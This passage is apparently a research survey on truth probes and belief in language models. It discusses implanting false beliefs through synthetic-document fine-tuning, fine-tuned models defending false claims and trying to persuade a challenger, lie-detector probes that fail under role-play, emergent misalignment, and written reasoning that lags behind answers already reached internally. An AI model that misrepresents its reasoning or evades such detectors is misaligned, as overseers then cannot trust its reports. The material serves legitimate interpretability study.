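*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and a score of −2 gives about 0.12. Training changes **w** in small steps so that *p* moves towards 1 for the true sentences and towards 0 for the false ones. The finished **w** is the truth direction for that layer. Training does not change the language model, and the probe receives only the activation, not the sentence.

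The researchers then test the probe on sentences it was not trained on. They report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Perfect sorting gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A result near 0 means that the probe almost always scores false sentences above true ones, so it has detected a systematic difference but with the sign reversed.

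A harder test is transfer, in which a probe is trained on one kind of sentence and tested on another. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported truth directions that transferred well. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with classifiers that use only the wording of the sentences. In one test the training sentences compared the sizes of numbers and the test sentences gave English translations of Spanish words. The wording-only classifier scored 0.49, no better than guessing, while the probes for two Llama models each scored 0.97. So those probes were using something the models had computed, not only the sentences' wording.

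Probes can fail to transfer even between much more similar sentences. After training only on sentences saying that one number is larger than another, the probes scored 0.07 and 0.55 on sentences saying that one number is smaller, and the wording-only classifier scored 0.00. A rule such as "true if the first number is big" would tend to give right answers on the first set and wrong answers on the second.

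### Early probes and the word "not"

According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes began as a tool for studying image classifiers, and Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell applied the technique to the truth of sentences in 2023. They used 6,084 statements on six subjects, including animals, companies and chemical elements. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, reasoning that any probe that still worked must have found a general representation of truth.

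Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and also got good accuracy, between 69% and 97%. When they tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy on scientific facts fell from about 82% to about 40%, which is worse than guessing. They then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data and retrained the probes, but accuracy on negated scientific facts reached only 53% to 60%.

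Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to find truth without using any labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes pairs consisting of a sentence and its negation. If the probe gives them probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, its penalty for the pair is

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a sentence and its negation. The second penalizes the probe for assigning 0.5 to every sentence. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often over 80%, in some cases slightly better than the models' own answers. Levinstein and Herrmann's version achieved a very low penalty but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, their probe gave an average probability of 0.97 to sentences without "not" and 0.04 to sentences with it. It had learned to detect the word "not", which keeps the penalty low because exactly one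 sentence in each pair contains that word.

Poulis and colleagues found that results on negated sentences depend heavily on the layer. In a Llama model with 32 layers, a probe trained on plain sentences about cities was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, and it separated true from false well only from the middle layers on. Perhaps the early layers represent whether the city and the country belong together. That would give "Paris is in France" a high score and "Paris is not in Australia" a low one, although both are true. Later layers could then combine this information with the "not".

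This can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because their probes failed at layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. Their model was older, and their probes were small neural networks rather than linear probes. Either difference might be responsible for the failures.

### Four criteria for a belief

These failures led Herrmann and Levinstein to ask what an internal state would have to do to count as a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, they propose four criteria, which are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a state meets all four, the more belief-like it is. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested the criteria with linear probes on both a model's main activations and single *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

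The accuracy criterion requires the state to be mostly right about things the model ought to know. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because they think beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if true ones help explain its success. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, as Lewis did for Karl, but it is much harder to judge what a model should reasonably believe after training on most of the internet than to check whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" is true. Mendozza and Søgaard found that large models meet the accuracy criterion well.

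Coherent states should not contradict one another, and rewording a sentence should make no difference. The method should give the same result for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also work for combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence, but this is an improvement on the early probes, which failed this criterion badly.

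Uniformity means that the same decoding method should work for every subject, including cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this is partly for the convenience of researchers, who want to know what a model believes on subjects where they have no labels. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but it would not have a single representation of belief. Mendozza and Søgaard found directions that were consistent across subjects when they trained probes on varied data.

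In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on sentences whose truth is a matter of definition, fact, logic, fiction or ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 when a model changed its answer to please a user or was instructed to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the data together did well in all these cases. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has many truth directions, some general and some confined to a few subjects, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of them.

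The last criterion, use, is that the model should rely on the state as people rely on beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate it with someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them, and he buys shares based on his own wrong predictions. Similarly, a probe could accurately classify statements as true or false using a model's internal states without identifying what the model believes or acts on.

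A researcher could test whether a model uses an internal truth signal by steering it away from treating "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, then asking it what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper over an umbrella, it was relying on that signal. Mendozza and Søgaard found that steering along their probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that such directions play a causal role in the inferences a model draws from sentences in its prompt.

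Ying and colleagues, however, found that steering their model along a direction specific to one subject made it more confident in correct answers, while steering it along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. The general direction therefore best met the uniformity criterion but did badly on the use criterion. A model might have one state that is uniform and another that it uses, but no state that is both, and separate evidence for each criterion would not reveal this.

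Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play roughly the right role. This is a reasonable conclusion about the attitude, but the criteria establish much less about its content. Coherence establishes the most, because checking whether two sentences contradict each other requires knowing what they mean.

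### True, false or neither

These probes can only place a sentence somewhere between true and false, but a person can also have no opinion about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a probe with a third option, "neither", and tested it on sixteen models. The results showed that truth and falsehood are not opposite ends of a single scale, so a low score for "true" does not necessarily mean that the model treats a sentence as false.

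In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used this probe to study how firmly a model holds its beliefs. They treat the probe's label "true" as belief, "false" as disbelief and "neither" as suspended judgment. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but has not ruled out "Oslo is in Sweden". Its belief about Oslo is then less secure than its belief about Paris.

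To measure the difference, they take a believed sentence *P* and pair it with every other sentence *x*, from the same set, that the model does not disbelieve. For each pair they run "Given *x*, *P*" through the model and probe the result. The stability of *P* is

γ(*P*) = (number of *x* for which *P* stays above the belief threshold) / (number of *x*)

The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the sentences that the probe counts as beliefs. If there are 200 other sentences and *P* stays above the threshold with 150 of them, γ is 0.75.

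Across twelve models, typical average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. Dies and colleagues then took pairs of beliefs with similar probabilities but different stabilities, and had a user challenge the model about each one three times. The model's confidence in the less stable belief moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, however, and the 95% confidence interval lay entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36. They also checked the probabilities for coherence. Almost none obeyed the laws of probability exactly, but adjusting each one by 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points would typically have made them coherent.

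Stability tests can provide evidence about a belief's content that a single truth score cannot. Whether "Oslo is in Sweden" undermines "Oslo is in Norway" depends on what the two sentences mean, just as removing a line from Stich's screen should stop some inferences and not others. If the sentence about Sweden undermined the belief but one about Paris did not, the belief would be behaving as though it were about the location of Oslo. The measure γ counts how many sentences undermine a belief without recording which ones, so studying content would require the full list.

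The category "neither" also mixes sentences whose truth value is unknown with sentences that may have no truth condition. Ben suspends judgment about the bridge, but he knows what would make "the bridge is open" true. Dies and colleagues' examples of "neither" contain invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Nobody knows what would make this sentence true, because there is no such city, and on some views it has no truth condition. A useful comparison would be "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way", which Herrmann and Levinstein mention as a clear claim that a model could not reasonably have an opinion on. If a model's activations differed systematically between the two kinds of sentence, they would distinguish a missing truth condition from an unknown truth value.

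*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) also examines the boundary between coherent and incoherent statements. Some incoherent statements, such as "The object is entirely red and not red at the same time," have a truth condition that nothing could meet, while others, such as "This sentence is false," seem to have no stable truth value. Lee gave Gemma 3, a small model from Google, 85 prompts based on 17 philosophical cases. A probe separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with at most 0.54 for classifiers based on length or wording. The model itself labeled 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including half of the plain contradictions. Lee presents the study as exploratory. Every coherent statement was a control written to match an incoherent one, so the probe may have detected some other difference between the two groups. At most,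 the result hints that models represent whether a statement could be true as well as whether it is true.

### From a truth value to a truth condition

Even a probe that met all four criteria perfectly could give "the bridge is open" and "whales are mammals" the same score, so the score alone would not be enough to identify a statement's truth condition.

The sentence itself may supply the truth condition. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an internal representation of truth as a tag that a model attaches to a sentence and then uses to work out what to write. A teacher's tick similarly has no subject matter of its own and endorses whatever answer it is placed beside. If the tag means "true", then a model that attaches it to "the bridge is open" is right exactly when the bridge is open, and the common view about Anna's belief also applies to the model.

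This depends on the tag meaning "true". If it means "commonly asserted", the model attaches it correctly whenever people commonly say that the bridge is open, even if the bridge is shut. A researcher would see the same sentence and tag in both cases, but the combination would have a different truth condition. Levinstein and Herrmann list many such alternatives, including "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe that detected any of these properties would have done well on the early datasets.

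Ordinary test results are weak evidence of whether an internal signal tracks truth or common assertion. In an invented example, a researcher tests 100 statements, of which 90 are both true and commonly asserted. Four are true but rarely asserted, such as "6,137 + 2,948 = 9,085", and six are false but commonly asserted, such as "people use only a tenth of their brains". A perfect detector of truth classifies all 100 correctly, while a perfect detector of common assertion gets only the last ten wrong.

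The researcher now adds 100 false statements that nobody asserts, such as "Rome is in Japan". Both detectors reject all of them, so the detector of common assertion now scores 95%. Real probes make mistakes for many reasons, so one that scores 95% could be a slightly faulty detector of truth or a perfect detector of something else. Adding more statements that both kinds of detector classify correctly won't show which it is.

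Labelling mistakes make this problem worse, because a probe learns to predict the labels. If the researcher believes the six popular falsehoods and labels them true, the detector of common assertion agrees with 196 of the 200 labels and the detector of truth with only 194. Training would then favour the detector of common assertion. Real datasets contain doubtful labels too. Levinstein and Herrmann found that one of Azaria and Mitchell's datasets includes the statement that humans have five senses, which isn't clearly true.

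Coherence can't single out truth either. Let *C*(*x*) mean that sentence *x* is commonly asserted. Then for any sentence,

Pr(*x* and *C*(*x*)) + Pr(not *x*, or not *C*(*x*)) = 1

The same holds for any other property in place of *C*, so a probe for "true and commonly asserted" can satisfy the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1. Requiring coherence across more complicated combinations of claims would eliminate some rivals, but not "true in world *w*", where *w* is any complete and consistent way things might have been. The same logic holds in all such worlds, so it can't be used to identify ours.

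Ying and colleagues' results with fictional sentences make it hard to rule out that probes detect something other than literal truth. Probes trained on sentences like "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" also worked on sentences like "Water boils at 100°C at sea level". The first sentence isn't literally true, because Frodo never existed. The probe results fit two interpretations. The direction the two kinds of sentence share might mean something like "correct in the setting that the sentence brings to mind". Alternatively, the model might treat the first sentence as short for "In the story, Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true. The direction would then mean "true", but the sentence would have a different truth condition from the one its words suggest.

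### Tests that would tell rival contents apart

To find out what a tag means, a researcher needs sentences on which the candidates disagree. Three candidates are that the sentence is true, that people commonly assert it, and that the prompt has just stated it:

| Sentence and prompt | True | Commonly asserted | Stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", alone | Yes | Yes | No |
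| "6,137 + 2,948 = 9,085", alone | Yes | No | No |
| "People use only a tenth of their brains", alone | No | Yes | No |
| "The capital of France is New York", after a post that says so | No | No | Yes |

Sums are a convenient test because a computer can produce endless true ones that nobody has written down. Poulis and colleagues used sums with up to three operations, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", as well as sentences that require counting. A probe trained on the sums could separate true from false, though only at later layers than for cities. Transfer between tasks got much worse as the number of steps increased. This could be because the probes trained on cities had found something closer to "commonly asserted" than to "true", or because the model had not finished the sum or had stored its result elsewhere. Successful transfer would be more informative than this failure, since common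 assertion could hardly explain it.

Poulis and colleagues also found that telling the model to judge whether a statement is correct changes the truth directions and can improve transfer between factual tasks. Levinstein and Herrmann suggested a similar approach in 2023 because a model might represent truth more clearly when the task requires it. If they are right, probing a model on sentences without such an instruction may underestimate what it represents.

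Another test keeps the sentence fixed and varies the situation. A researcher could describe two bridges to a model, vary which of them are open, and probe the model's internal state for "the North Bridge is open" each time. If the probe's score is high in exactly the situations where that bridge is open, the state has the pattern of a truth condition and not merely a truth value. Levinstein and Herrmann propose a version with probabilities, in which the prompt describes an urn containing six yellow balls and four purple ones. The correct degree of belief in "the ball drawn is purple" is then 0.4, and it should change with the proportion of purple balls. Nobody has ever asserted anything about that particular urn, so what people commonly assert can't explain the result.

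Such tests do not rule out the third candidate, because the bridge or urn exists only in the text given to the model. To separate what is true from what the prompt states, a researcher can vary the credibility of the prompt's claim. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) told models that the capital of France is New York and attributed the claim to either an encyclopaedia or an anonymous Reddit post. They then turned the models' activations into text and compared how often the true and false answers appeared. A positive score means that the true answer dominated. For Gemma 3 27B, the median score was 0.45 with no false claim, −0.22 with the claim from Reddit and −0.40 with the claim from the encyclopaedia. Mentioning New York as a city, without the false claim, lowered the score only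 to 0.34. So the activations reflected the reliability of the source as well as the words in the prompt, although in this model even the Reddit post made the false answer dominate.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues set truth aside and count as a belief whatever representation guides the response, partly because it is difficult to separate what is true from what a model represents as true. Their measure complements a truth probe because it shows whether the model is dealing with Paris or New York, which a truth probe does not. But "Paris" alone has no truth condition. It can be true or false only as an answer to a question such as "What is the capital of France?" The researchers also point out that a representation can guide a response without the model holding it true.

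Steering could also help show whether the tag means "true" or "commonly asserted". Suppose a researcher steers a model so that it treats "the North Bridge is open" as having the tag. If the tag means "true", the model should plan routes over the bridge. If it means "commonly asserted", the model should predict that local people will say the bridge is open, but its routes should stay the same. The usual test after steering is to ask the model whether the statement is true, but this is less useful because the model might rely on either property to answer.

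### Whether a predictor of text can aim at truth

Some philosophers and computer scientists think no result of this kind could show that a language model has beliefs. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan argues that a bare model only calculates which words are likely to come next. Predicting that "Burundi" will follow a phrase about Rwanda's southern neighbour is not the same as knowing where Burundi lies. If it were, he says, knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" would amount to knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense. A model may contain knowledge in the way an encyclopaedia does, but nobody thinks an encyclopaedia literally believes anything. Shanahan concludes that the mechanisms inside a bare model cannot themselves be sensitive to whether its sentences are true.

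Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, keeping track of what is true could help a model predict what people write. They don't claim that it must, since accuracy, or even having beliefs at all, sometimes brings little advantage, and they regard the question as mostly empirical. The probe results support them. Probes trained only on statements about numbers also separate true translations from false ones, so the activations they read are sensitive to something much closer to truth than to wording.

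The reply also suggests that a good predictor would represent both what is true and what people say is true, because it has to continue both encyclopaedia articles and conversations between people who believe popular myths. Researchers should therefore expect to find both in the same model, which makes it more important to determine which one a given probe detects.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, raise an objection that Levinstein and Herrmann's reply doesn't fully answer. They grant that a model's internal states may represent the world and may even be true, but argue that whether a state is a belief depends on the standard by which it counts as defective. If someone falsely believes she is the head chef of a French restaurant, her belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there would be nothing wrong with merely imagining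 it. A model trained only on text is rewarded for predicting that text, so a false representation that improved its predictions would not be defective. On this view, such a representation has a truth condition but is not a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein note that evolution selected human minds for reproduction, not truth. Yet human beliefs are still defective when they are false. If truth can become the standard for our states even though it was only a means to survival, anyone who denies that it could become the standard for a model's states in the same way needs to give a reason. Hofweber and colleagues argue that further training can give a model's states the function of being true, for example when people rate its answers for truthfulness. Selecting the training text for its truth or connecting the model to a camera might do the same. Shanahan disagrees about human ratings, and says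 that his point also applies to models trained on them.

Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot uses one that has had this further training, so the objection from the standard of correctness may apply to few of the systems people talk to. But Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters can only reward what they believe to be true, and this brings back the problem of rival contents. Ying and colleagues also found that further training does not always make a model's representations of truth more alike. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on ordinary truths detected answers given to please a user with an AUROC of 0.74 before the further training and 0.62 after it.

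For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring the strength of a belief from the model's answers instead of with a probe. They ask "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, *A*, and all the ways of disagreeing, *D*. The model's degree of belief in *p* is then *A* / (*A* + *D*). If it agrees with probability 0.6, disagrees with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoids the question, its degree of belief is 0.75. One advantage is that the question specifies what the belief is about, provided the model understands it as the researcher does. But the method measures only the beliefs a model reveals, and Hofweber and colleagues say it would not work for a model that had learned to lie.

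## When a model's sentences and its internal states come apart

Hofweber and colleagues measure belief by taking a model's answers at face value, as people usually do with each other. If Anna sincerely says that the bridge is open, Ben can report her belief in her own words. He wouldn't do that if she were acting in a play, assuming the claim for the sake of argument, or talking through a problem whose answer she already knew. Chatbots seem to do all three, and researchers have compared what models write in these cases with what probes decode from the models' activations.

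### Teaching a model something false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make language models believe false claims, then tested how deep the belief went. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and 24 false claims of four kinds:

- recent events that the model's training data doesn't cover, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025
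- earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022
- technical claims that sound right, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- flagrant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, then tried different ways of getting this description into the model. One was a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. Claude wrote 20 versions for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective. Another was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which they generated 40,000 textbook passages, news articles and other documents consistent with the claim, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and trained the model further on the mixture. A third method, which directly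 edits particular facts in the weights, did badly on almost every test.

Someone who merely recites a claim won't use it when another question depends on it. To test whether models would, the researchers implanted false claims and gave the models tasks that depended on them. For example, after implanting the claim that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F, they asked for smart oven code or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. A Claude model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. Both the prompted and the fine-tuned models used most of the false claims in these tasks, though they used the flagrant ones less often.

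Prompted and fine-tuned models responded very differently when the researchers challenged them. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on a false claim and should answer "according to what you actually believe". In another, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while fine-tuned models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model that it was wrong. Longer reasoning made little difference. A fine-tuned Qwen model changed its position partway through its reasoning in no more than about 10% of cases.

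The synthetic documents were all in English, but the fine-tuned models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. So whatever the training changed wasn't tied to a particular string of English words.

### Standard and adversarial probes

Slocum and colleagues also trained a standard truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or fine-tuning, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the corresponding true claim as false, except for the most flagrant falsehoods. This is a problem for using such a probe as a test of belief, because the prompted models abandoned their claims under pressure and the fine-tuned models didn't, yet the probe gave similar results for both.

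A stricter test uses an adversarial probe to check whether *any* direction separates the implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe to label the implanted falsehoods as false, using 59 of the 60 subjects at a time, and tested it on the remaining one. Without the implanted true facts, the probe could have succeeded just by detecting that a claim came from fine-tuning.

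The adversarial probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed every fine-tuned claim about recent events and three of the five about earlier events. A linear probe could not distinguish those missed claims from what the model had learned through ordinary training.

The claims about recent events are the weakest evidence of successful implanting, because the unmodified model already favoured many of them. The real events were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so the false version was often that nothing had happened. The claims about earlier events are better evidence, since the training data contradicted them.

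We also can't conclude that the model disbelieved the claims that the probe caught. The researchers found that the probe responded to features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have relied on this difference. Similarly, Anna might remember learning a fact from a very odd book and still believe it.

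The case for saying that a model believes a claim is strongest when the model learned the claim in training and it conflicts with little else the model knows. Training on an obvious falsehood can leave a model in a much less settled state. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If belief requires a sentence to play the same part throughout a person's thinking, as Stich's screen does, then neither "it believes this" nor "it doesn't" describes that model well.

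*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that researchers can't be sure a model holds a belief they have tried to implant through training. To find out whether the training worked, they have to use essentially the same methods as for any other belief, so implanting doesn't give them a known belief against which to check their probes.

### Playing Darwin

A chatbot playing Charles Darwin will assert things Darwin believed that scientists have since rejected, such as that light waves travel through a luminiferous aether. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether the internal truth signal changes when a model does this. They had Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller Qwen model play ten historical figures and five general types of character, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

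For each character, they compared two sets of 120 false statements on matching topics, one that the character would have believed and one that the character would have rejected. Since both sets are false today, a probe that detects only truth should score them alike. If playing Darwin makes the model take on Darwin's view of the world, the scores for the statements he would have believed should rise towards those of true statements.

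The lightest methods were a system prompt describing the character and a list of biographical facts that did not name him. The researchers also fine-tuned models on 300 answers in character. A more thorough method, Open Character Training, started from a written account of the character's voice and worldview and included training on self-descriptions. For comparison, they used models with *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training on something like bad medical advice makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

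They put the probe scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also put a false claim in the model's mouth, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded how often the model defended it. Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The results for Llama were:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
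|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because its probe score covers only statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while its other two figures cover all the subjects tested. The effect was largest for those statements, and the scores for neutral falsehoods hardly moved.

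A system prompt made the model identify itself as the character every time, and fine-tuning on answers in character did so 98% of the time. The model's internal signal mostly did not shift to match the character's beliefs. The character did have some effect, since probe scores fell less for falsehoods he would have believed than for those he would have rejected. This held for all 15 characters under prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, but the falsehoods they would have believed still scored well below the true statements.

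The model also seems to represent separately what the character would say. A second probe, trained to tell the two sets of falsehoods apart, was 95% accurate, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. So the activations carried both kinds of information at once, much as an actor can know what Darwin would say about the aether and also that the aether doesn't exist.

Open Character Training made this separation less clear. It raised the scores of the character's false beliefs and also made the Llama model 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern truths. Someone who only talked to the resulting Darwin character might not notice much difference from a lightly trained one, but the more thorough training had begun to change what the model treated as true.

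Defence rates are a rough guide to belief, because they also depend on how readily a model withdraws claims in general. Misaligned Llama defended ordinary true statements only 35% of the time, against 56% for the falsehoods, but it would be odd to conclude that it had stopped believing most ordinary truths. Comparing rates within one model is more useful. After fine-tuning on answers in character as Darwin, Llama defended 65% of the truths Darwin would have accepted, 14% of his false beliefs, and under 1% of the falsehoods he would have rejected. It often withdrew one of his false beliefs while still speaking as Darwin.

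### The default belief

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) defines a model's *default belief* as a stance it consistently expresses in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant, when it has no incentive to lie. The model might keep this view while it plays another part. To identify default beliefs, the researchers asked the model each question five times while it was in the assistant role. By their definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the earth is flat, even though the character is sincere. They admit that this isn't a clear case of deception, but point out that the user receives the same false information either way.

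One dataset contains 8,916 answers from two of Google's Gemma models and Llama 3.3 70B. The models gave some answers as the assistant and others as characters, such as a medieval physician or an orthodox Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Most existing probes seemed to distinguish the true answers from the false ones quite well. But every false answer followed a prompt describing a character and every true one followed the assistant's prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which kind of prompt was used.

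The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character's prompt. For Llama, one probe's AUROC dropped from 0.90 to 0.33, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, probably because a truthful answer from a flat-earther disobeys the instructions. In a separate test, a model had to answer in square brackets, but the only correct answer offered was in round ones. Nearly all the existing probes scored the wrong answer in square brackets higher, because they had been tracking whether an answer followed the instructions.

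One of the probes that failed for Darwin was similar to the one Sturgeon and colleagues used. It was trained on plain factual sentences and scored only 0.63 on the characters' answers, even in the easier test. The choice of layer may explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues' probe fell to chance on chat-format text at layers 24 to 30 of Llama, so they took their main readings at layer 56, where it scored 0.92. Another difference is that they mostly supplied the false statements as if a user had written them, but their results hardly changed when they moved the statements into the model's own turn.

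Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe, adding examples in which the model was instructed to answer wrongly. The probe scored 0.98 for Llama even when both answers followed the character's prompt. So at least one direction still separates what the assistant would say from what the character says while the character is speaking.

That direction might represent the default belief or the truth. The researchers discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so the two always match in their data. The implanted facts can help separate them. A model trained to say that Roman concrete absorbs methane has a false default belief, and a probe for default belief should classify the claim as true. Slocum and colleagues' standard probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true. That suggests such probes track the model's own view, including its mistakes, though the same probe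 also classified false claims as true when they came only from a prompt.

Defining default belief by what the assistant says restores the link between sincere assertion and belief, but only by assuming that the assistant is sincere. If the assistant consistently said something other than what the model internally treated as true, the definition would still count the assistant's words as the belief.

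### Who the believer is

Whether Darwin's claim about the aether expresses a belief depends partly on whose belief it would be. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) distinguish the network from the characters whose words it produces. In their account, a network first learns to imitate all kinds of people and fictional characters in its training text. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users talk to. They think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as readers discuss the beliefs of characters in a story.

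Marks and colleagues' own example makes it hard to leave the network out. When a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may share the mistake. Marks and colleagues suggest that when an assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the network probably doesn't know the right number either. But an author who knows better, or who shares the mistake, has something very like beliefs. We can distinguish Darwin's mistakes from the model's only if the network has some state that Darwin's words could contradict.

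One could reply that this state belongs to the Assistant, who is still present in some way while the model plays Darwin. The experiments don't settle this, because the Assistant's view and the network's best information usually match. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether anything in the system has aims beyond those of the characters it produces.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters are real and have their own beliefs. On this view, a character emerges in a conversation and is kept going by a user and one or more models together, so it isn't part of any one model. The paper draws on Daniel Dennett's view that something has beliefs if attributing them is an efficient way to predict and explain what it does. By this standard, the lightly trained Darwin is a poor candidate for believing in the aether, because anyone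 who attributed that belief to him would expect him to defend it, and he usually backs down at the first objection. The more thoroughly trained Darwin is a much better candidate.

Other philosophers, like Goldstein and Levinstein, look for the believer in the conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, and that it has "quasi-beliefs" whether or not it has a mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider this kind of virtual instance one of three strong candidates for where the mind is. The other two are the persona within one instance and the persona that belongs to the model.

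The choice of believer affects how one should report the same experiment. An implanted fact is in the weights, so it is present in every conversation and could be a belief of the model or of the Assistant in general. A prompted fact exists only in conversations with that prompt, and if each conversation has its own believer, it might count as that believer's short-lived belief. The truth probe would then be the wrong tool for reading the Darwin character's beliefs, and the second probe, which detects what Darwin would endorse, might be the right one. But "the aether transmits light waves" has the same truth condition whoever believes it, so a researcher can work out whether the claim is true before deciding whose claim it is.

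### Working towards an answer already reached

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A reader naturally takes "I need to recall this term" to mean that the model hasn't yet found the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether the written steps lag behind the model's activations. They gave two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, four-option multiple-choice questions. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test that mostly requires recall, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

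The study used three methods to predict, at successive points in the reasoning, which letter the model would eventually choose. The first was a probe on the model's activations. The second cut the reasoning short and made the model answer. In the third, another model read the text so far and judged whether it indicated an answer. A linear probe on a single token did little better than chance, so the study used an *attention probe*, which learns which tokens to weight most and combines their activations.

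On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the model reading the text became accurate only later. On the hard questions, all three began near chance and improved together, at least for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers compared how fast the probe's accuracy rose during the reasoning with how fast the reading model's did. A gap of zero means the text revealed the answer at the same rate as the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text revealed the answer more slowly than its activations did.

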